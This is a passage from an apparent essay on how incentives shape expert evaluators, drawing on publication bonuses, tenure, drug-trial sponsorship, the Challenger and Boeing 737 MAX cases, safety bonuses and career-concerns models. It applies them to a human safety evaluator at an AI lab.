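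Some paid scientists a cash bonus for each article in a recognised international journal. The bonus was about 7.5% of salary in Turkey, could exceed 20% in South Korea and could reach 50% or more in China. Other countries gave more money to universities that published well, or tied scientists' promotion and salaries to their publications. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) reports the estimated effects:

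| New reward | Countries | Papers submitted | Papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each article | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | No clear change |
| More funding for the university | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | No clear change |
| Promotion or higher salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

The cash seems to have led scientists to submit more papers without improving their quality. Much of the extra work fell to the editors and reviewers who had to read them. A lab that offered cash for each confirmed fault could likewise receive many weak reports, even if it paid for few of them.

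The finding about careers is less certain, because it comes from only two countries, Germany and Spain, which may have changed other things at the same time. Franzoni and colleagues say they can't test whether any of the rewards caused the differences. Their data also came from only one journal, and some scientists might submit a paper there as a gamble. The fall in acceptance rates under cash bonuses became statistically uncertain when they added further controls. The firmest result is the large increase in submissions from countries that paid cash.

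### Output and risk after tenure

University tenure protects academics from dismissal for unpopular or unsuccessful research. It is closer to a judge's post than to a Howard Hughes appointment, which is reviewed after five years. Supporters hope tenure frees academics to take risks, while critics expect them to put in less effort.

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, followed the academics who passed through 50 leading economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Their output and the share of their papers that became "home runs" (papers with exceptionally many citations) both peaked around the time they got tenure and fell steadily for the next ten years. The pattern was similar in the ten best departments, and for people who had waited longer or shorter times for tenure.

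In other disciplines, publication rates typically rise sharply before tenure and peak just before it. They then usually stay high in biology, chemistry and other fields where academics run laboratories, but fall substantially in mathematics and sociology. Across these fields, academics with tenure do more novel and risky work but write fewer highly cited papers.

Laboratory scientists may keep publishing because they need new grants to support their students and staff. If so, tenure protects their jobs, but they are still under pressure to publish. The peak is also partly an effect of timing, because universities grant tenure to people whose recent work has gone unusually well, and some of them would have had less luck afterwards in any job.

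The decline in highly cited papers fits both the fear that tenured academics stop trying and the hope that they attempt harder problems, since those who do may fail. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that failing at something innovative looks a lot like shirking. Labs have the same difficulty judging their evaluators, and even counting citations over many years doesn't remove it.

### What happens when a company pays for the study

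A scientist may explore boldly and still shade her conclusions in favour of whoever funds the work. The best evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies often fund trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared studies with and without industry funding. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 industry-funded studies would.

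Lundh and colleagues found no clear difference between the industry studies and the others in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random or kept track of them afterwards. The industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only for these familiar signs of quality would have missed the bias.

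One innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, but this can't explain the results of trials that compare rival drugs directly, because the drugs can't all be better than each other. Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). When a drug company had paid for the trial, the published summary favoured that company's drug in 90% of cases.

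A sponsor can get such results without anybody falsifying data. It can choose a question likely to favor its product, such as whether the drug reduces one particular symptom. It can also compare the drug with a rival given at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

The sponsor also influences which results other people see. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with files on 74 trials held by the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 did not appear, and another 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

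Even when researchers publish their results in full, they can describe them too favorably. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same sets of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its maker had funded the trial. Differences in the trials' design and patients explained little of this gap, but the choice of which results to publish seemed to explain much of it.

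A lab can influence its safety findings by deciding which dangers to test for and how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. It can also leave an awkward test out of the public report, or describe a worrying result as an isolated case. Giving the evaluator a fixed salary and a secure post would do little to prevent this, because her managers can make most of these choices after she has done honest work.

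Turner and colleagues could expose the missing trials only because companies had to send their results to a regulator. Someone who reads a lab's safety report usually has no second set of records to compare it with, so drug trials probably understate the problem in this way. They may overstate it in another way, because a drug company earns money directly from a favourable trial, whereas a lab that misses a serious fault may suffer when customers find out.

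### Where early and late research belong

A university usually has less to gain from a particular result than a company does. It also gives researchers more freedom, but has less power to make them work on what other people need. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses this difference to explain when research should move from universities into firms. Williams sets out the model, which starts from evidence that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom.

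Research in the model passes through several stages before it yields something to sell. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach that may carry the idea to the next stage, or pursue a puzzle that interests her. Let α be the chance that she prefers the practical approach, p the chance that this approach succeeds, and V the value of reaching the next stage. A university pays her a wage R and lets her choose. A firm can order her to take the practical approach, but she dislikes working on something she wouldn't have chosen, and needs z in extra pay to make up for it. She doesn't know in advance which approach she will prefer, so the firm has to add (1 − α)·z to her wage. The expected gains are:

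university: α·p·V − R

firm: p·V − R − (1 − α)·z

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − α)·(p·V − z). The firm does better when p·V is greater than z, that is, when the expected value of the practical approach exceeds the scientist's dislike of taking orders.

Suppose the wage is $100,000, z is $200,000, α is 75% and p is 50%. The firm must then pay $150,000. Near the end of a project, when the next stage is worth $2 million, the firm can expect to gain $850,000 and the university $650,000. Near the beginning, when the next stage is worth $280,000, the firm can expect to lose $10,000 and the university to gain $5,000. This work is better done at the university until the next stage is worth $400,000.

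Scientists who choose their own puzzles may also open new lines of research, which is a further advantage of universities in the model. In support of this, Murray and colleagues (2012) found that when scientists gained freer access to certain genetically engineered mice, more new researchers began to use the mice, and they explored a wider range of questions.

Some safety research fits the model well. Nobody yet knows how best to tell whether an AI model is concealing its aims, and researchers who choose their own approaches may discover methods that a manager wouldn't have requested, so universities and independent institutes suit that work. Fitting a proven safeguard to a particular AI model is a late stage, with a clear goal and a deadline, and a lab can do it faster.

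Testing a model before release also looks like late-stage work, because it requires the finished model and has a deadline. But the argument for moving late-stage research into firms assumes that a firm uses its control to make the project succeed. In a safety test, the most valuable result for the public may be one the lab doesn't want, and control over the researcher's approach lets the lab steer her away from it. The argument therefore applies much more to building safeguards than to judging whether they work.

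The assumption about universities is also doubtful for AI. An academic has little freedom to study a frontier AI system if she can't afford the computing power or the lab won't give her access. So some early safety research may have to take place in labs, even though under the model it would take place elsewhere.

Labs may also take up promising safety research too late, because much of its value goes to other people. In the example, a firm that received the whole value of the next stage would break even once that stage was worth $300,000. A firm that received only a quarter would wait until the stage was worth $1.2 million. A university would have to carry the work further than is optimal in the model, or someone else would have to pay the lab to take it over.

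## Engineers: professional duty under commercial pressure

Most engineers work for the company whose product they have to evaluate. They have a written duty to the public, but they lack a judge's job security and a university scientist's freedom to choose problems. Their record is therefore a good test of whether people follow professional norms without these protections.

### The duty and the exemption

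American states license engineers much as they license doctors. An applicant usually needs an engineering degree and several years' experience, and must pass written exams. Some plans must carry a licensed engineer's signature and stamp, and a state board can revoke the licence of an engineer who approves unsafe work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the best-known statement of an engineer's duties in the United States, requires engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must disclose conflicts of interest, and may not accept a commission that depends on the outcome if it could compromise their judgement. This last rule applies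 the economists' advice to pay experts the same whatever they conclude.

The code also requires engineers to serve their employer as "faithful agents" and to keep its information confidential unless the law or the code permits disclosure. Public safety comes first if it conflicts with these duties. But the code gives little help to an engineer with only a suspicion, because it doesn't specify how strong her evidence must be before she goes over her managers' heads. The evaluator with 3 odd runs in 300 would have the same difficulty if the code applied to her.

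Many engineers never need a licence. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) describe in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* how professional associations campaigned for licensing in the early twentieth century. Most employers opposed strict rules, but accepted licensing if they could still use unlicensed staff for most tasks. In 2012, 31% of civil engineers had a licence, compared with about 9% of electrical and industrial engineers. Massachusetts's count, *Total Licensed MA Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors as of date given* (2024), lists one licensed aeronautical engineer at each date from 2003 to 2012 and none in 2013.

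An industrial exemption lets a manufacturer's own employees design its products without a licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counts 53 states and territories with a licensing exemption of some kind. *Licensure Exemptions*, an NSPE position statement revised in 2023, calls for an end to these exemptions because exempt engineers don't have the same legal and ethical obligations as licensed ones. The public affairs branch of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers supported the industrial exemption (ASME, 2014), though not necessarily on behalf of the whole society. It offered to reconsider if state boards made it easier to use one state's licence in another.

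NSPE's members would gain from a rule that made companies hire more engineers like them, although Hur and colleagues found that licensing had only small effects on the engineering labour market.

A disaster in Massachusetts strengthened NSPE's case. In September 2018, a gas company was replacing old mains in the Merrimack Valley when high-pressure gas reached people's homes, causing explosions and fires. The company had reviewed the construction plans without noticing a critical omission. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates pipeline accidents, wanted a licensed engineer to approve such plans. It asked the 31 states that exempted gas projects from this requirement to remove the exemption (NTSB, 2019).

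An engineer who stamps a plan is personally answerable for it and can lose a licence as well as a job. It is harder to show that licences would prevent disasters in general. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022) links the exemptions to failures including the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. But most industrial engineers work without a licence, so most of industry's successes also came from unlicensed engineers.

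### The night before the Challenger launch

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for NASA, had spent the previous evening arguing against the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published their testimony.

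Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch time. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, told NASA officials by telephone that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. They asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get the data. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

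George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of it.

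Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready. That evening, he and his colleagues had to try to prove that the rocket would fail. They couldn't, and nobody could have, because five of *Challenger*'s six joints of this type held even in the cold. This reversal of the burden of proof probably mattered more than anything in the engineers' charts. If an AI lab releases a model unless the evaluator can prove it dangerous, 3 odd runs in 300 will never be enough to stop the release, but a single odd run might delay it if the lab waits until someone has explained the result.

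The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Boisjoly thought the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, and he had felt it himself in the tone of the call.

The engineers found the danger and objected to it, and to that extent they followed their professional norms. But their objection didn't reach the launch director or the two most senior shuttle officials, who could have stopped the launch. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had heard it. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it. This case requires a third factor, the chance that the report reaches someone who can act on it. If a warning must pass through three managers who each pass on 80%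 of the warnings they receive, only 51% will reach the top (0.8³).

Boisjoly accepted the decision once the managers had made it. He told the Commission that managers had the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing, and told NASA officials that he wouldn't want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. They replied that it was not his concern. Neither man appealed to anyone above the officials on the call, although NSPE's clause about another "appropriate" authority might seem to require it.

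### How a fault came to seem normal

NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, after serious damage on one flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

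The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The joint's designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a booster came back with slightly damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal to them, and they had to extend the limit only slightly to accept slightly worse damage.

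Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures and its standards of good engineering, and that the disaster could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with the astronauts' lives. Those standards worked against Boisjoly on the night before the launch, because NASA expected numbers to support his concern and he had photographs.

If Vaughan is right, people can faithfully follow a professional norm while the norm becomes less safe. An evaluator who sees a few missing log entries in every new model may stop noticing gaps that would have alarmed her two years earlier.

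One objection to Vaughan's account is that a wish to please a customer explains the final night more simply than a slow change in standards does. Another is that the specialists had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The people who had grown used to the risk were mostly those with a schedule to keep. Some critics also think Vaughan lets individual managers off too lightly by spreading the blame across a culture.

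Another weakness of the theory is that it works backwards from a disaster. Every complex organisation tolerates some departures from its plans, and most of them do no harm, so a manager needs a way to recognise the dangerous ones in advance.

Better use of the data would have helped. On the night before the Challenger launch, participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear relationship between damage and temperature. The Commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This comparison might have met NASA's demand for numbers, but the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare.

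A second accident made Vaughan's theory more convincing. In 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat these strikes largely as a maintenance problem.

### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee published a detailed account of the aircraft's development in September 2020.

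The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of checking new aircraft to employees of the manufacturer, who examine designs and approve them on its behalf. Boeing had roughly 1,500 of these representatives. They had to protect the FAA's interests while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the 737 MAX as a small change from earlier models, so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

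In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although several of the representatives knew about it. Another representative asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

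In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how many people gave in to the pressure. It may also have missed some of the most effective pressure, because people who have come to see a demand as normal won't describe it as undue.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative a manufacturer proposes and to assign advisers whom the representatives can consult. Managers who interfere with representatives can face civil penalties. Boeing also reorganised how it managed its representatives. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that this had made interference harder, but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determined whom Boeing would furlough first.

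The pressure continued after the reform. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations. In one case, an employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for its delivery date, even though the representative had found that it didn't meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

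The representatives had a legal duty, a direct line to the regulator and, after 2020, some protection from interference. They still depended on Boeing for their pay. An evaluator with a written right to report concerns outside her lab would have the same weakness if her managers still set her salary.

### Earnings targets and injuries

Famous disasters are a poor sample because launches that engineers rightly stopped don't lead to inquiries. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used a much larger sample, comparing injury records from American workplaces with analysts' forecasts of each firm's earnings. A firm's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly, so managers whose firms are close to the forecast have a strong reason to raise profit slightly.

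Firms that met or just beat the forecast had more injuries than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider reports injury rates of about one worker in 24 and one in 27, respectively. In a firm with 10,000 workers, that would be about 417 injuries instead of 370.

The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), adds that the relationship was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised firms' compensation costs more, and among firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk.

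The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. A busy year could increase both output and accidents, but it should also help firms beat their forecasts comfortably, and firms that did so had fewer injuries. Attention from investors isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates in firms that more analysts followed, perhaps because the analysts also monitored managers.

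### Nuclear plants that had to make a profit

Evidence from nuclear power suggests the opposite. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American reactors moved from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity on a competitive market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that remained under price regulation.

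The measures of safety included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and seems to have improved, even though they generated much more electricity.

It is less certain that deregulation improved nuclear safety than that it did no harm. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns. The estimated effect became much smaller, and when they excluded 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

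Hausman argues that safety is profitable because an unsafe reactor has to shut down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes an operating profit of $30 per megawatt-hour, a ten-day shutdown costs its owner $7.2 million. If $500,000 of maintenance lowers the chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it saves $720,000 on average, so an owner who cares only about profit will pay for the maintenance.

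Suppose a warehouse manager can save $500,000 by cancelling safety training just before the end of the quarter. The resulting injuries will cost the firm $300,000 over the next three years, and cost the injured workers another $1 million. The cut would do more harm than good, but it would be profitable for the firm and help it meet its forecast. Even if the injuries cost the firm $600,000, the manager might still make the cut, because the saving would arrive this quarter and most of the cost would come much later.

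The two studies are therefore compatible. Profit protects safety when a lapse soon becomes expensive for the company itself. Caskey and Ozel's exceptions fit this explanation because compensation costs and the loss of government contracts make injuries more expensive for the firm. Their sample also barely overlaps with Hausman's. According to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), it covered 868 firms and left out regulated industries.

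Hausman's explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. It may fail when a plant is about to close anyway, because the owner has little future profit to protect. The explanation is also weaker for catastrophes, since the law limits the owner's liability for the damage. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study relies on smaller events that are probably correlated with it.

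A frontier lab is like the reactor's owner when customers would notice a fault within days, but like the warehouse when a fault would appear rarely and mostly harm strangers. People who want AI labs run like nuclear plants would therefore need to give someone the power to shut a lab down.

### Bonuses for safety

A company can also try to offset commercial pressure by paying people for safety. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, based part of its executives' annual bonuses on injury rates and the potential severity of incidents. In April 2010, an explosion on the rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and caused an enormous oil spill. A year later, the company told shareholders that, by these measures, 2010 had been its best year for safety, and paid executives part of the safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives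 gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

The claim could be statistically correct, because Transocean employed thousands of people and one explosion had little effect on the average. On the day of the disaster, managers from Transocean and from BP, which had hired the rig, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

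BP had already had a major accident at a site with a low injury rate. An explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. Reports published in 2007 by the US Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had relied on low rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Texas City's injury rate had reached a record low in 2004, although three workers died there that year.

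Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Keeping flammable or poisonous materials under control is a separate job, which engineers call process safety. Boots and handrails prevent falls, but they wouldn't have prevented the explosion at Texas City, which a faulty gauge on a tower of flammable liquid helped cause. Many companies had assumed that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing small ones would prevent large ones. This is sometimes true of falls, but much less so of explosions.

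Catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure of safety. Suppose a well-run refinery has one every 1,000 years on average, and a badly run one has one every 100 years. The badly run refinery still has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the other, so a bonus for a decade without one would usually reward both. Better measures include small leaks, overdue inspections and failures of safety equipment, which happen often enough to measure and are more closely related to explosions than minor injuries such as twisted ankles are.

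Even a good measure can fail if people stop reporting. In the mid-2000s, Walter Cardin was a safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants. He concealed or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, which helped his employer collect over $2.5 million in safety bonuses. In 2013, a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

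It is unclear how common such concealment is. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, found only two studies testing whether safety bonuses reduce the reporting of injuries. Neither found an effect, although several experts believed that some schemes did reduce reporting. Concealment is hard to study because concealed injuries don't appear in the records.

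Group bonuses could make people more likely to hide incidents, because a worker who reports a cut hand may cost the whole crew its bonus. The peer pressure that keeps partners in a firm working late would then discourage reporting. If a lab paid its safety team a bonus for a year without serious incidents, an evaluator who reported the missing log entries might have to explain to her colleagues why they had lost it.

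## Reputation as an incentive

An evaluator who cost her colleagues a bonus by reporting the missing log entries might also wonder what they would say about her to her next employer. Even on a fixed salary, she has a reason to protect her reputation. Economists call this motive career concerns.

Career concerns and professional norms can lead to the same careful work, but career concerns do so only when others will see it. A plumber who solders neatly only where the customer will look is protecting his reputation, while one who is just as neat behind a wall that nobody will open for forty years is following a norm. Much of an evaluator's work is also unseen, since few people will ever read her notes on a search that found nothing.

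### How employers learn who is good

The standard model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982 and again, in a journal, in 1999. At the start, nobody knows how able a worker is, including the worker. Employers can't write a contract that pays for results, but they can see the results and they compete to hire him, so each year he earns what they expect him to produce. His result in any year is

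result = ability + effort + luck

Employers can work out how hard someone in his position will try. They subtract that from the result, which leaves ability plus luck, and then adjust their estimate of his ability:

new estimate = old estimate + w·(result − expected effort − old estimate)

w = v/(v + σ²)

Here v measures how unsure employers still are about his ability, and σ² is the variance of luck. When employers know little about him and luck matters little, w is close to 1 and they judge him mostly by his latest result.

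Suppose employers guess that a new salesman's ability is worth $60,000 a year and expect his effort to add $20,000. They are as unsure about his ability as about his luck, so w is 1/2. He brings in $100,000, which is $20,000 more than they expected, and they raise their estimate of his ability by half of that, to $70,000. Each year they have less left to learn about his ability, so w falls. By his tenth year it is 1/11, and the same $20,000 surprise would raise their estimate by only about $1,800.

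A good year early in his career also affects more of his later pay. Over a 30-year career, effort that brings in an extra $1,000 in his first year raises his later pay by a total of about $3,000. The gain falls to about $1,070 in his tenth year, about $400 in his twentieth, and nothing in his last. He therefore works too hard when he is young and too little when he is old. Employers expect his long hours and aren't fooled by them, but he can't cut back, because employers would attribute his lower sales to a lack of ability.

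*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics but left the main results intact. Academic economists behave much as his model predicts, with their output peaking around the time they get tenure. The model does not fit state supreme court judges, who wrote longer and better-researched opinions when their workload fell, even though most are in their last post.

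A thirty-year-old evaluator has most of her career ahead of her, so in Holmström's model she has a strong reason to impress someone. Holmström also found that the incentive lasts if ability keeps changing, because old results become a poor guide to current ability. Test methods go out of date so fast that an evaluator may have to prove herself again with each generation of AI models.

Her difficulty is the size of σ². If the variance of luck were nine times that of ability, w would start at 1/10, and an employer would learn little from the number of serious faults she found in one year. Reputation therefore has the same measurement problem that makes bonuses unsuitable for her. But future employers, like peers, can use evidence that can't be written into a contract, such as how she answers a hard question about her methods.

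### Clear and vague missions

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, argue that career incentives depend on how much the market can learn about people from what they do now. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999) applies this to government agencies. Officials with several missions have weaker incentives, especially when the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is really pursuing.

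Reputation can be a stronger incentive when a job is narrow, because outsiders can tell what the person was trying to do well. A coastguard that only rescues people has a strong reason to become good at rescues. If it also polices fishing and inspects ships, a good year for rescues may just mean that it neglected its other duties. A lab's safety team can easily end up in this position. Its members may test models, write policy, advise product designers and reassure journalists, and outsiders can't tell which of these a particular member was focusing on. Someone whose whole job is to find out whether models can help make a nerve agent can earn a reputation for it, but she may ignore an odd result that has nothing to do with nerve agents.

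Dewatripont and colleagues also find that professionalization creates a sense of mission. One reason may be that when a profession has shared standards, outsiders know what a good evaluator should do, so her reputation is more informative.

### Why wanting to look accurate can distort a report

Reputation also affects what people report, even when they have no stake in the decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who sees private evidence and wants only to seem well informed. She gives an opinion to an audience that later compares it with the facts, and in general she does not report her evidence truthfully.

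In their simplest example, there are two possibilities, and the expert's evidence points to the right one with average probability a. The audience begins by giving one of the possibilities a probability of q. She will report her evidence truthfully only if

1 − a ≤ q ≤ a

In other words, she can afford to contradict her audience only if its confidence doesn't exceed her accuracy.

Consider the evaluator in the week before the launch. Everyone at the lab thinks there is a 95% chance that the model is safe, and her tests give the right answer 80% of the time. She takes the missing log entries as a sign of danger. The chance that the model is dangerous is now

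(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

Her managers ought to want this number, since it is more than three times what they had assumed. But if she has to call the model either safe or unsafe, "safe" will be right 83% of the time, so she will choose it if she cares mainly about looking accurate. Managers who understand this incentive then learn nothing from the report, because she would have written the same thing whatever she found.

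If her tests were right 97% of the time, the same warning sign would mean a 63% chance of danger, and she would report it. She could also give her managers the 17% figure instead of a verdict, but concern for her reputation would interfere with that too. In *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert whose evidence varies in strength can credibly convey its direction but not its strength. If her audience took her figures at face value, she would shade them towards what it already expected, for fear that an extreme forecast would make her look poorly informed.

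Sometimes the bias is instead toward exaggeration. Able experts tend to hold more extreme views, so an expert who knows her own ability may overstate her beliefs to look able.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), a laboratory experiment, some participants reported private information and others judged how well informed the reporters were. Misreporting was common even where the theory allowed for honesty. The judges had trouble working out what the reporters were doing and, contrary to the theory, reacted more strongly to accuracy when misreporting was more likely. When computers acted as judges, reporters learned to tell the truth if the outcome was highly uncertain and the computers treated reports as truthful. The results support the general worry about reputational incentives better than they support the details of the model.

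### Ten reports and one piece of evidence

The problem gets worse when experts report one after another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

This could happen in a lab with the same numbers. Its staff think a new model has a 70% chance of being safe, and they consult ten evaluators in turn, each of whom is right 80% of the time. The first has an incentive to report her result honestly, because her 80% accuracy is higher than the initial 70% chance. She reports that the model is safe, which raises the chance to 90%. The second then has no incentive to disagree. If her own tests suggest danger, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 70%, so "safe" is still her better bet. Each later evaluator faces the same choice, so the lab gets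 ten reports that the model is safe, but only the first adds any evidence.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to make similar mistakes, because then someone who is wrong along with others looks less foolish. In a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding generally happens even without similar mistakes, as in the example. But similar mistakes make herding stronger, and evaluators who share test software will tend to miss the same faults. A lab can avoid much of the problem by having each evaluator write down her conclusion before she sees anyone else's.

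### False alarms and averted disasters

These examples assume that the audience eventually learns the truth, but after a successful warning it often doesn't. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) describes an adviser who tells an investor not to back a start-up. If nobody else funds it either, the investor never finds out whether it would have made money, and can judge the advice only by what seemed likely beforehand.

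When people already doubt the start-up, this makes rejection a safe choice for the adviser. Camara and Dupuis predict too many rejections in such cases, and suggest that a critic may pan an unknown director's film despite liking it. Before the launch of an AI model, the audience usually leans the other way:

| | The model has the fault | The model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She warns and the lab postpones | Nobody sees the accident that she prevented, but everybody sees the delay | Everybody sees the delay |
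| She clears it and the lab launches | The fault may appear late, or never, and others missed it too | The launch goes well and she was right |

Colleagues can't tell the two outcomes in the first row apart. Since they initially thought the model was probably safe, they will tend to treat both as false alarms.

If the engineers' warning had stopped the *Challenger* launch, the shuttle would have flown on a warmer day and its seals would probably have held. People at NASA might then have remembered Roger Boisjoly as the man who delayed a launch over a worry he couldn't quantify.

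The direction of the bias depends on what the audience believes. In a lab whose staff already fear the new model, an evaluator could repeatedly recommend delay without anybody proving her wrong. Someone who hopes to work for a group that campaigns about AI risk may also gain more from raising an alarm than from reporting a dull, reassuring result. Camara and Dupuis add that, where the audience leans towards caution, a high reputation can make an expert less credible, because her warnings are more likely to stop the project and so less likely to be tested.

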